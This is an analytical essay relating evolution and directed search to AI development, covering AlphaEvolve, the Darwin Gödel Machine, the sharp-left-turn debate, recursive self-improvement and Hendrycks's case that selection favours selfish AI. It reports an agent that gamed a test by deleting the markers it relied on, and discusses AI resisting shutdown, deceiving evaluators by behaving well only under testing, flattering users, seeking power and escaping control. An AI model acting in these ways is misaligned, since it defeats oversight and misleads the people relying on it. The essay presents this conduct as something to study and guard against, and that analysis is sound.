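We know more about the trials Wilbur and Orville Wright ran in their wind tunnel. In 1901 their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 miniature wings in it. In their formula, lift equals the wing's area times the square of the air speed, times a constant for air pressure, times a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. After measuring the coefficient on a few inches of sheet metal, they could calculate the lift of a full-sized wing. Their 1902 glider had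 longer, narrower wings and flew far better, and they added an engine the next year.

The formula did not give the Wrights the right wing shape, so they still needed trials. They used it to work out what to measure and how to apply the results to a real aircraft. A bad wing wasted a scrap of metal instead of causing a crash. Campbell could fairly call this substitute trial and error, but the Wrights could also use their measurements to design a wing they had never tested.

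### Falling costs

Many products get cheaper by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. In 1986 the economist John Muth suggested that this happens because workers search at random for better techniques. James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sidney Redner and Jessika Trancik extended the idea to products with linked parts in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

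Suppose an engineer can't change any component of a machine without also changing *d* − 1 others. At each attempt, she picks a component and draws new costs at random for all *d*. If the new versions cost less in total, she keeps them; otherwise she goes back to the old ones. Let *C* be the current total cost of these *d* components as a fraction of the maximum, and assume *C* is small.

The chance that one new component costs less than *C* is C^γ, where a higher γ means cheap versions are harder to find. For *d* new components to cost less than *C* in total, each one must cost less than *C*. The chance of success is therefore proportional to C^(dγ). When an attempt succeeds, it lowers the cost by some typical proportion of *C*, so

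average fall in C per attempt = k × C^(dγ + 1)

where *k* is a constant. As the machine gets cheaper, successes become both rarer and smaller. After a large number of attempts *t*, the solution is approximately

C = (dγkt)^(−1/(dγ))

This is a power law, which means that each doubling of *t* cuts the cost by the same percentage. If engineers make attempts in proportion to output, the same is true of each doubling of output. With γ equal to 1, the model gives these results:

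| Components that change together, *d* | Fall in cost per doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

When some components have more links than others, a single number for the whole design, its "design complexity", replaces *d*. McNerney and his co-authors suggest that engineers could speed up progress by reducing the links between components.

The model shows that blind search could produce these curves, but so could informed search. Suppose engineers know enough to make every attempt 100 times as likely to succeed, which makes *k* 100 times as large. With five linked components, costs are then about 60% lower after any given number of attempts, but each doubling of attempts still cuts them by 13%. We therefore can't tell from the 13% alone whether the engineers searched blindly.

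The problem gets worse if the engineers learn as they go. If *k* grows in proportion to the number of attempts, a machine with ten linked components follows the same 13% curve as a machine with five linked components built by blind engineers. Counting the links would help us tell the two cases apart, but only if we also knew γ, which is hard to measure separately. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes the related criticism that random-search models leave out what technology gains from science.

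### Calculated steps in AI training

AI developers use both calculation and selection, and we can observe their methods more directly than those of violin makers. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient training calculates how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors.

A simple network might have one weight, *w*, and multiply its input by *w*. If the input is 2, the right output is 6, and *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. If the training program subtracts 0.1 times the slope from *w*, *w* rises to 2.6. The output is then 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64.

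Gradient descent breaks Campbell's rule that a blind trial can't use the direction of the previous error. A blind method would nudge the weights at random and keep the nudges that reduced the error. Half of all small random nudges do so, whether the model has one weight or a billion. But with a billion weights, a random nudge typically changes the error only about 1/32,000 as much as a gradient descent step of the same small size.

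But the calculation finds only a small change that reduces error on the training examples, and doesn't account for what the network will be like a million steps later. Nobody chooses most of the internal machinery that develops, and engineers can understand the training procedure without understanding the network it produces. The variation is therefore highly directed, but with little comprehension of the result, as Dennett expected of post-intelligent design.

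Like Frank's lone network, a single training run involves no Darwinian selection. Selection occurs when developers train several versions and keep only one. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, which is more like how Skinner's rat learned. Even then, the training program calculates how each weight should change.

### Programs that search for programs

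AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is much closer to Darwin's scheme. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs that improves through a loop resembling natural selection:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt.
2. The system picks some of the better programs and puts them in a prompt for a language model.
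3. The language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best return to the population.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, the population might soon consist of near-copies of one another. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two common remedies. One splits the programs into separate "islands". The other, called MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

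The language model that proposes AlphaEvolve's variants has learned from a great deal of human code, so the variants are not blind. They are much more likely to run than random edits, and presumably more likely to help. To place AlphaEvolve on the scale from blind to directed, we would want to know how often its variants improve on the programs they modify, and how often random edits to the same programs do.

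People also direct the search through the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they should have asked for only after seeing early results. So the language model's knowledge, selection among programs and the people who kept changing the evaluator all contribute to a new mathematical construction that AlphaEvolve finds. We can't determine how much each contributed from the result alone.

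Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried to separate some of these contributions in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such a machine would be about as far from blind variation as a designer could get, since it would never need to try anything out. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are generally infeasible. Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing.

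Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. The archive starts with one agent. In each round, the system picks parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Each parent edits its own code to produce a child, which then takes a coding test. Children that still work join the archive, and the system discards the rest. The language model inside the agents never changes, and the agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

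The best agents solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, which both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never modified themselves. The other built only on the latest agent instead of using an archive.

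This is better evidence than a record score because it shows that self-modification and the archive each contributed. The system satisfies Lewontin's conditions about as clearly as any technology does, since it has parents, offspring and differences in success that depend on inherited code. But the scores can't show that such systems will keep improving indefinitely. The same tests guided the selection, so some of the gain may come from fitting those tests, and the language model that proposed every edit did not improve.

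Newer systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) share experience, which may help them but makes it harder to tell which agent descends from which.

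### Hypotheses that people choose

Most AI research still begins with a person's guess about what might work. Researchers usually have reasons for their guesses, but the reasons can be weak. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind most language models, tried several variants of one of its layers. Some worked better than the standard version, but he offered no explanation and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". He took the variants from a family of designs that had already done well elsewhere, so his guesses weren't blind, but he needed the experiment to find out which ones to keep.

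The three ways of making AI differ in where the changes come from and in how much sorting follows:

| | Source of changes | What happens to them | Do rival copies compete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient training | Calculation from error | Nearly every step stays | Not within a single run |
| Program search | A language model's proposals | An evaluator keeps the best | Yes |
| Human research | Researchers' hypotheses | Experiments, colleagues and budgets decide | Yes, between methods |

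Gradient training is the most directed of the three over short distances. Program search is less directed, since it produces many failures and relies on the evaluator to remove them. Human research ranges from designs that follow from a calculation to lucky guesses like Shazeer's.

In practice, program search, gradient training and human design depend on one another. AlphaEvolve's language model proposes sensible changes because gradient training fitted it to code that people wrote, and researchers chose how to train it. If developers hand more of their research to program search, the variation will still be directed rather than blind, as far as the language model's training allows, and the evaluator will have to catch the model's mistakes.

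## How directed search changes the speed and direction of change

People predicted that evolution by design would be fast long before programs rewrote their own code. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1991) forecast that within fifty to a hundred years people would create a new class of organisms, some of them in computers, that would then reproduce and evolve. They expected these organisms to evolve extremely quickly because parents could pass on what they had learned, and because new traits would come from design instead of guesswork. In Lamarck's theory, a giraffe that stretches its neck has calves with longer necks, whereas in Farmer and Belin's version the giraffe decides that longer necks would be useful and edits its calves' genes.

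Farmer and Belin's precedent was human culture, which took people to the moon in perhaps 50,000 years, far too short for genetic evolution to achieve anything similar. They expected people to do the editing at first, much as car makers revise their blueprints, and the artificial organisms to take over as they became more intelligent. They guessed that computers would match the raw power of a human brain by about 2025, but thought software progress was much harder to predict. They didn't estimate how much faster designed evolution would be, or how much of the speedup would come from inherited learning and how much from design.

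### Three ways to adapt

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) does both in a simple model. The model is abstract, but it fits a plant that makes two kinds of seed. In a wet year only the wet-year seeds survive, and in a dry year only the dry-year seeds do. Each survivor leaves *m* offspring. Plants in the same lineage all make the same fraction *f* of wet-year seeds. Even if 80% of years are wet, a lineage that makes only wet-year seeds dies out in the first dry year. The best *f* equals the probability of a wet year, *p*, which here is 0.8.

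Growth compounds, so Lo and Zhao measure it by the average of its natural logarithm:

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage that uses *f* instead of *p* therefore loses

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Information theorists call this quantity relative entropy and use it to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. Near the best *f*, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so halving the gap cuts the loss by about three-quarters.

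Suppose the climate changes so that 80% of years are wet, up from half. A few plants already happen to have an *f* of 0.8, while the rest have 0.5. The adapted lineage grows 1.6 times as much as the old one in a wet year, but only 0.4 times as much in a dry year. The old lineage's loss, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, is therefore 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.193. Over many years, the adapted lineage gains about 21% on the old one per generation.

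Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population could adapt. In Darwinian evolution neither lineage changes, so the adapted lineage has to replace the old one. The old lineage's share eventually shrinks at the rate Δ. The population's loss shrinks twice as fast, at 2Δ, because it depends on the square of the gap.

In Lamarckian evolution, which adds selection to guided variation, the old lineage also learns, closing a fraction λ of its remaining gap each generation. If λ is 0.3, *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.59 and then 0.653. Each generation, the gap shrinks to 70% of its previous size and the loss to about 49%, so the long-run rate is −2 log(1 − λ). Δ no longer matters in the long run, because selection has less to act on as the lineages become more alike.

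Lo and Zhao's agent-directed evolution adds search. Before learning, the agent generates *n* variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, from zero up to ρ. An evaluator keeps the best one. A low ρ means the problem is hard, so even a lucky variant closes little of the gap. Search adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −log(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. On the easiest problem, where ρ is 1, G is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 2.08 for four variants.

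| How the population adapts | Long-run rate | In this example | Generations for a thousandfold fall in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.39 | 18 |
| With inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 10 |
| With learning and four variants, ρ = 1 | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 4.88 | 1.4 |
| With learning and four variants, ρ = 0.5 | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 1.75 | 3.9 |
| With learning and four variants, ρ = 0.1 | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.88 | 7.8 |

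At a rate of 0.39, the loss shrinks to about 68% of its previous size each generation, and at a rate of 4.88 it shrinks to less than 1%. The last column gives only a rough estimate of how long adaptation would take, because it assumes that the population adapts at its long-run rate from the start.

The ranking agrees with Farmer and Belin, but it compares rates per generation, and generations differ in length. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 18 generations in six hours, while a company that takes a month to produce and test each new version of an AI system needs two months for two generations. Designed evolution is therefore faster in practice only if each round of design is short enough.

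Lo and Zhao's formula also shows how much of the gain comes from choosing among variants. On the easiest problem, every variant moves in the right direction, so the rate rises by 2 even with a single variant, when the evaluator has nothing to choose between. The other three variants add another 2.17. About half of the gain from search on this problem therefore comes from directed variation, and the rest from choosing among variants.

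Extra variants help less and less. On the easiest problem, going from four variants to 100 raises the rate from 4.9 to 11.1. If each variant can close at most half the gap, no number of variants can raise the rate above 2.1. An agent that cared only about speed would still make as many variants as it could. As an example, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents searched in parallel for 88 hours.

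An agent that also wants to save resources should search less on hard problems. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, and λ is 0.1, the agent uses the fewest resources by making nine variants when ρ is 1, three when ρ is 0.2 and none when ρ is 0.005.

### When good variants are rare

Selection alone also takes longer to start working when the best variant is rare. If only one plant in 10,000 has the new best mix of seeds, its descendants need log(10,000)/Δ, or about 48 generations, to become common enough to affect the average. The population's loss starts to fall at the rate in the table only after that. If one in a million has it, the delay is about 72 generations.

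Learning removes this delay because the whole population improves without waiting for a few plants to take over. Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations in which the best *f* moved from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 was already adapted, λ was 0.1 and ρ was 0.5. Cutting the loss to 1% of its original size took about 145 generations with selection alone and 22 with inherited learning. With search, it took 6.2 generations when the agent made one variant at a time and 3.9 when it made ten.

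But weak learning can hinder selection. In the example with wet and dry years, λ must be above about 0.175 for learning to give a higher long-run rate than selection alone. If λ is 0.1, the rate with learning is 0.21, compared with 0.39 for selection alone. The old lineage improves just enough to avoid replacement by the adapted one, and then takes a long time to close the rest of the gap. Learning would still be faster at first if the adapted lineage were very rare.

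### Improving towards the wrong target

So far the evaluator has rewarded the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao then suppose that it rewards some other behaviour, and that the agent's search and learning are directed towards that behaviour too. They prove that the agent approaches the wrong target at the same rate as it would have approached the right one. It gets there sooner if it generates more variants. Someone who watched only the scores would see steady improvement in both cases.

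The harm from a wrong evaluator depends on which value of *f* it rewards. Suppose the right value is still 0.8 and the agent starts at 0.5, with a loss of 0.193. If the evaluator rewards 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.026 and stays there, so a slightly wrong evaluator is much better than none. If it rewards 0.2, the loss rises to 0.83. If it rewards 0.95, the loss falls until the agent reaches 0.8 and then rises to 0.14, while the agent's score keeps rising. More search would only make the agent pass 0.8 sooner.

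Lo and Zhao's real example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers tested whether agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on.

The population can recover even if the agent doesn't, because selection depends on the actual weather and not on the evaluator. The adapted lineage eventually outgrows the misdirected one, and the population's loss then falls at a rate equal to twice the misdirected lineage's remaining loss. If the evaluator rewards 0.2, the population's loss falls a thousandfold in about four generations. If it rewards 0.7, the same fall takes about 134, because the misdirected lineage is at only a slight disadvantage. Selection is therefore slowest to correct evaluators that are nearly right. It also needs an adapted lineage to favour, and there might not be one if every AI developer relied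 on the same faulty test.

The theorem is convincing about scores, but Lo and Zhao's proof assumes that variants always move towards the evaluator's target. Real attempts often fail, even when skilled people make them, as in the programming contests. If each variant were as likely to move away from the target as towards it, all four would move away in one generation out of 16, and the evaluator would have nothing worth keeping. The agent would then approach any target more slowly, including a wrong one.

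Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, so selection alone can never produce the right behaviour in a population where nobody has it. Mutation would eventually produce it, though perhaps only after a long time. But their Darwinian population starts with some individuals who have exactly the right behaviour, which blind variation usually can't provide. The model is better evidence for the order of the three rates than for the size of the differences between them.

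The agents also do not get better at improving themselves. λ, ρ, *n* and the evaluator stay the same from one generation to the next, so the loss falls at a steady long-run rate. Farmer and Belin's precedent was more dramatic because the arrival of human culture changed the rate itself.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares drew a more alarming forecast from human evolution. He expects that some AI system will become good at things far outside its training, and could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He also expects its alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) to fail at about the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

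On speed, he argues that natural selection produced minds general enough to work out rocket engineering without ever selecting people for that skill. Humans then used machines to fly faster and higher than any other animal and to carry far more.

The argument about direction starts from natural selection, which rewarded leaving descendants but gave people appetites for food and sex rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. Once people were clever enough to understand that sex leads to children, they invented condoms to prevent pregnancy. Soares fears that an AI trained to let people switch it off might similarly learn to allow this out of habit, without adopting it as a goal. A more capable version would infer that staying switched on helps it achieve almost any other goal.

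Soares explains why a system's abilities would carry over to new situations when its alignment didn't. Accurate thinking helps with nearly every task, so many different kinds of training push a system towards the same general abilities. He thinks nothing pushes its goals towards human ones as strongly.

This differs from the failure in Lo and Zhao's theorem, where the agent ends up doing exactly what a faulty evaluator rewards. Natural selection favored traits that actually left more descendants, and people still came to want other things. A developer could therefore fix every error in the evaluator and still have Soares's problem.

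### Pope's reply

AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans pulled ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns disappears when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain making two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the species' genes once. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Culture, which in Lo and Zhao's terms raised λ from nearly zero, could therefore have caused a jump in the rate of progress without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

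AI developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs and keep the results, so they discard far less learning than evolution does. To recreate the human jump, Pope says, a developer would have to run an outer process like evolution over a vast number of inner learners, give the inner learners billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and delete each one soon after it had learned something. Researchers have tried much milder versions. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop as in its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation.

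Pope compares forecasters who rely on evolution to engineers who worry that their cars will explode because another company's cars did. If that company had used landmines as hubcaps, the explosions would be no reason to expect anyone else's cars to blow up.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that understanding one episode in evolution doesn't make the rest irrelevant, and that forecasters who applied Pope's standard consistently would have to discard nearly every historical comparison. That is a fair objection to Pope's broadest claim, but it doesn't restore this particular precedent as evidence. Anyone predicting a sudden jump in AI still has to say what would cause it.

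The history is also more complicated than Pope suggests. Many young animals learn from their parents, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation, so genes were never the only thing passed between generations. AI agents can still lose what they learn about a piece of software when a long task ends, unless they leave notes. Better ways of keeping that knowledge could speed up progress, but nobody has shown that the gain would be anything like 100,000-fold.

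Pope has the better argument about speed. Human evolution shows that a new way of passing on knowledge can abruptly change the pace of progress, but we can't infer from it whether AI developers still have such a change ahead of them.

The argument about direction is harder to settle. Pope thinks modern people are a poor example of a trained system behaving differently in a new environment, because each person learns from the surroundings they grow up in. A child raised among supermarkets is more like a new training run on new data than an old model put to a new use. This weakens the comparison with condoms, but it doesn't show that AI systems will keep the goals their developers wanted. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

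### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capabilities. He thought AI systems could cause one by doing AI research, or by collecting new training data much faster than human scientists could. He expected either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. Soares considers AI improving AI only one possible route to the sharp left turn, because humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

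Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same performance with less computing power. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

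Two feedback loops matter. Past improvements can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new improvements, *b* is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities, and *c* is the effect of those capabilities on the pace of new improvements. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8. AI then speeds up research, but the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so growth slows. If *c* rises to 0.8, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates.

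So AI systems could take over AI research completely without causing runaway progress. The mathematician I. J. Good assumed otherwise in 1965, writing that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI capabilities, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since coding agents arrived is about 9%, and they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising recently. If these percentages stayed constant, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and about four times as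 productive at 15%.

The estimate comes from AI engineers' reported productivity gains, and Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. Engineers may save a lot of time on coding but still have to wait for experiments. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes less than twice as fast. Shortages of training data, computing power or researchers with good judgement could limit progress in the same way. AI might also improve mainly at optimising AI systems and have much less effect on the rest of the economy.

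Fast progress is not enough to show that research is feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and finds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Suppose one company's researchers make 100 improvements a year by themselves, and every ten improvements lead to five more. The total levels off at 200 a year. Another company starts with only five, but every ten of its improvements lead to 11 more. The second company's progress is feeding on itself, but for a long time it makes far fewer improvements than the first.

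According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, when companies share their improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single company does. Measurements from one laboratory could therefore miss the change.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, concludes that the model is not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it does not cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. That agrees with the 9% estimate, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and a large effect could still fall below the threshold.

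The 2026 evidence therefore fits Pope's expectation of gradually strengthening feedback better than it fits a sudden jump. But it is weak evidence against Soares, who warned in advance that his theory predicts few early signs, and it tells us little about alignment. As evidence on alignment, Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in AI capabilities, and expected none of the techniques to fail catastrophically when developers combined them with any of the advances. For example, developers can still use human ratings to train a model's behaviour after finding a more efficient way to train the underlying model. This is reassuring about similar improvements, but people chose all the advances on the list. If AI systems chose the improvements instead, a mistake in how they judged their successors could carry over from one version to the next.

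## The case that selection will turn advanced AI against human interests

Soares fears that one developer's AI could learn the wrong goals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the danger would remain even if some developers avoided this, because others would make less scrupulous AI systems that spread faster. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition will determine which systems people keep and copy, and that the winners will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't need to understand this for the behaviour to spread.

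His argument has four premises, and only some of them are about biology:

| Premise | What it is about |
| --- | --- |
| AI development meets Lewontin's conditions | How people make AI |
| Competition makes selection strong enough to override developers' intentions | Markets and military rivalry |
| Selection favours selfish traits | Biology |
| Reciprocity, kinship and group selection won't protect people | Biology, and what people will have to trade |

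The premise about Lewontin's conditions is the easiest to accept. Firms and armies want different things from AI, so there will be many varieties. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify old models or reuse their designs and training data. Some systems also spread further than others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but users still switched to Chrome. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

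Hendrycks concludes that only the intensity of selection remains in question. But Lewontin's conditions also leave open which traits will spread. Vacuum cleaners meet the conditions too, and competition hasn't made them a threat to their owners. Hendrycks would reply that AI agents pursue goals with little supervision and, unlike vacuum cleaners, can influence whether people keep or copy them.

### Competition

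Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its AI agent "don't break the law" and a less responsible rival that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival's agent has all the same options, plus some profitable illegal ones. In his scenario, after months without mistakes, companies stop checking their agents' work to save money. They give the agents vaguer goals and access to bank accounts, and eventually let them hire and fire people. Companies that refuse to give up this control lose business to their competitors.

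The larger the advantage, the faster this happens. Suppose 1% of agents have the looser instruction, and each generation companies make 5% more copies of them than of the others. The looser agents become the majority after about 94 generations, or nearly eight years if there is a new generation every month. With a 20% advantage, it takes about 25 generations, or about two years. But if fines and lost customers outweigh the profits from breaking the law, the looser agents die out instead. We can't predict which will happen from biology, because it depends on courts and customers.

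Armies may have less choice. In another of Hendrycks's examples, military leaders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They might reasonably take the risk. If countries took the same risk in ten separate crises, the chance of losing control at least once would be about 65%.

Hendrycks thinks competition is already eroding safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and could also learn other games, but its decisions are much harder to explain. The shift from Deep Blue to AlphaZero is evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that customers will choose a dangerous product over a safe one that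 works equally well, since AlphaZero was far more capable than Deep Blue.

### Selfish traits without selfish intentions

Some traits that help an AI spread, such as usefulness, are good for its users. But an AI can also spread by seeming useful. If developers reward answers that people believe to be true, they will also reward false answers that people believe, and may end up with an AI that flatters its users.

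Self-preservation can spread just as easily. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to switch off the first, even if neither system has any wish to survive. He also expects selection to favour systems that acquire money and influence, since these help with almost any task an owner might set.

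Deception is harder to remove by selection, because a deceptive system can still pass the tests. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. An AI that could tell when developers were testing it might similarly behave well until its release. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, partly because people with such tendencies often restrain themselves when they might get caught.

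These are plausible ways for undesirable traits to spread, but Hendrycks also uses "selfish" for much less sinister behaviour. He says an AI is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job. A power loom would also count as selfish by that standard, so examples of automation don't help to show that selection will favour AI systems that deceive their owners.

### What people could offer in return

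Natural selection also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it might protect people. Animals can gain from helping others that are likely to return the favour, as when vampire bats share blood with hungry members of their group, or from a reputation for being helpful. But Hendrycks expects that AI systems far more capable than us would get little in return for helping us, just as people seldom cooperate with ravens.

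This is a claim about economics, and an economist could object that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than a typist may still gain by hiring one. But trade doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living. Tractors left most working horses without a job because a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

Kinship can make altruism spread without any repayment. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

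r × b > c

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between people and AI systems *r* is effectively zero, and no benefit would be large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) He adds that AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to us, so kin selection might lead them to favour their own kind.

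Group selection favours traits that help a group beat other groups, even when those traits disadvantage the individual. A group of only AI systems would outcompete a mixed group of people and AI systems unless the people contributed something. Groups whose members cooperate can also be vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops.

Hendrycks argues that we could rely on moral reasoning to keep intelligent machines from harming people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. If each of these conditions had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34%.

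These arguments explain why AI systems might not cooperate with us if nobody intervened. They don't rule out choosing AI systems for their cooperativeness, which several of his countermeasures try to do.

### Making selfishness less successful

Hendrycks recommends using many protections at once, since each has weaknesses that others might cover. Developers should reward the right behaviour, which is difficult. In one boat-racing game, an AI scored higher by circling to hit the same three targets repeatedly than it would have by finishing the race. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, a separate program that blocks harmful actions, and build tools to look for dangerous plans inside the AI's network.

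To decide what AI should value, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for different ethical theories negotiate and vote. Theories that people think are more likely to be true get more delegates. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would act together against any member trying to seize power. He admits that this would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and would be catastrophic if the group turned against people.

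He recommends that governments regulate AI as strictly as aviation and avoid giving AI systems legal rights for several decades. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate to an unprecedented degree to remove the competitive pressure that his argument assumes. If cooperation cut the looser agents' advantage from 5% to 1%, they would need about 460 generations to become the majority instead of 94, which would give people much longer to notice and stop them.

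### Breeders and ecosystems

"Evolvable AI", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, makes a related case that relies more on biology. It was written by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a co-author of the papers on copying between neural circuits. They define evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". An evolvable system could therefore pass on changes in the model itself, in how it learns or in where it runs.

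Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in ecosystem scenarios. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that we are further from that danger than they suggest. He and Müller's group disagree mostly about how easily a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one.

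One reason to expect rapid evolution is that AI systems could borrow parts that already work. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from other bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion that a language model could similarly predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that performs them. Suppose an ability requires four changes that are useless separately, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of arising when a program copies itself. All four would arise together about once in 10^24 copies, whereas borrowing the finished code takes one successful transfer.

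This makes a fast change more plausible, but it also makes selection less important to the explanation. A model that deliberately looks for code to help it survive is already acting as if it wanted to survive. That goal would still need explaining, and it could have come from training.

### Breeding for intelligence

People have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, attributes this to breeders selecting for traits that don't affect their ability to control reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at opening gates. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

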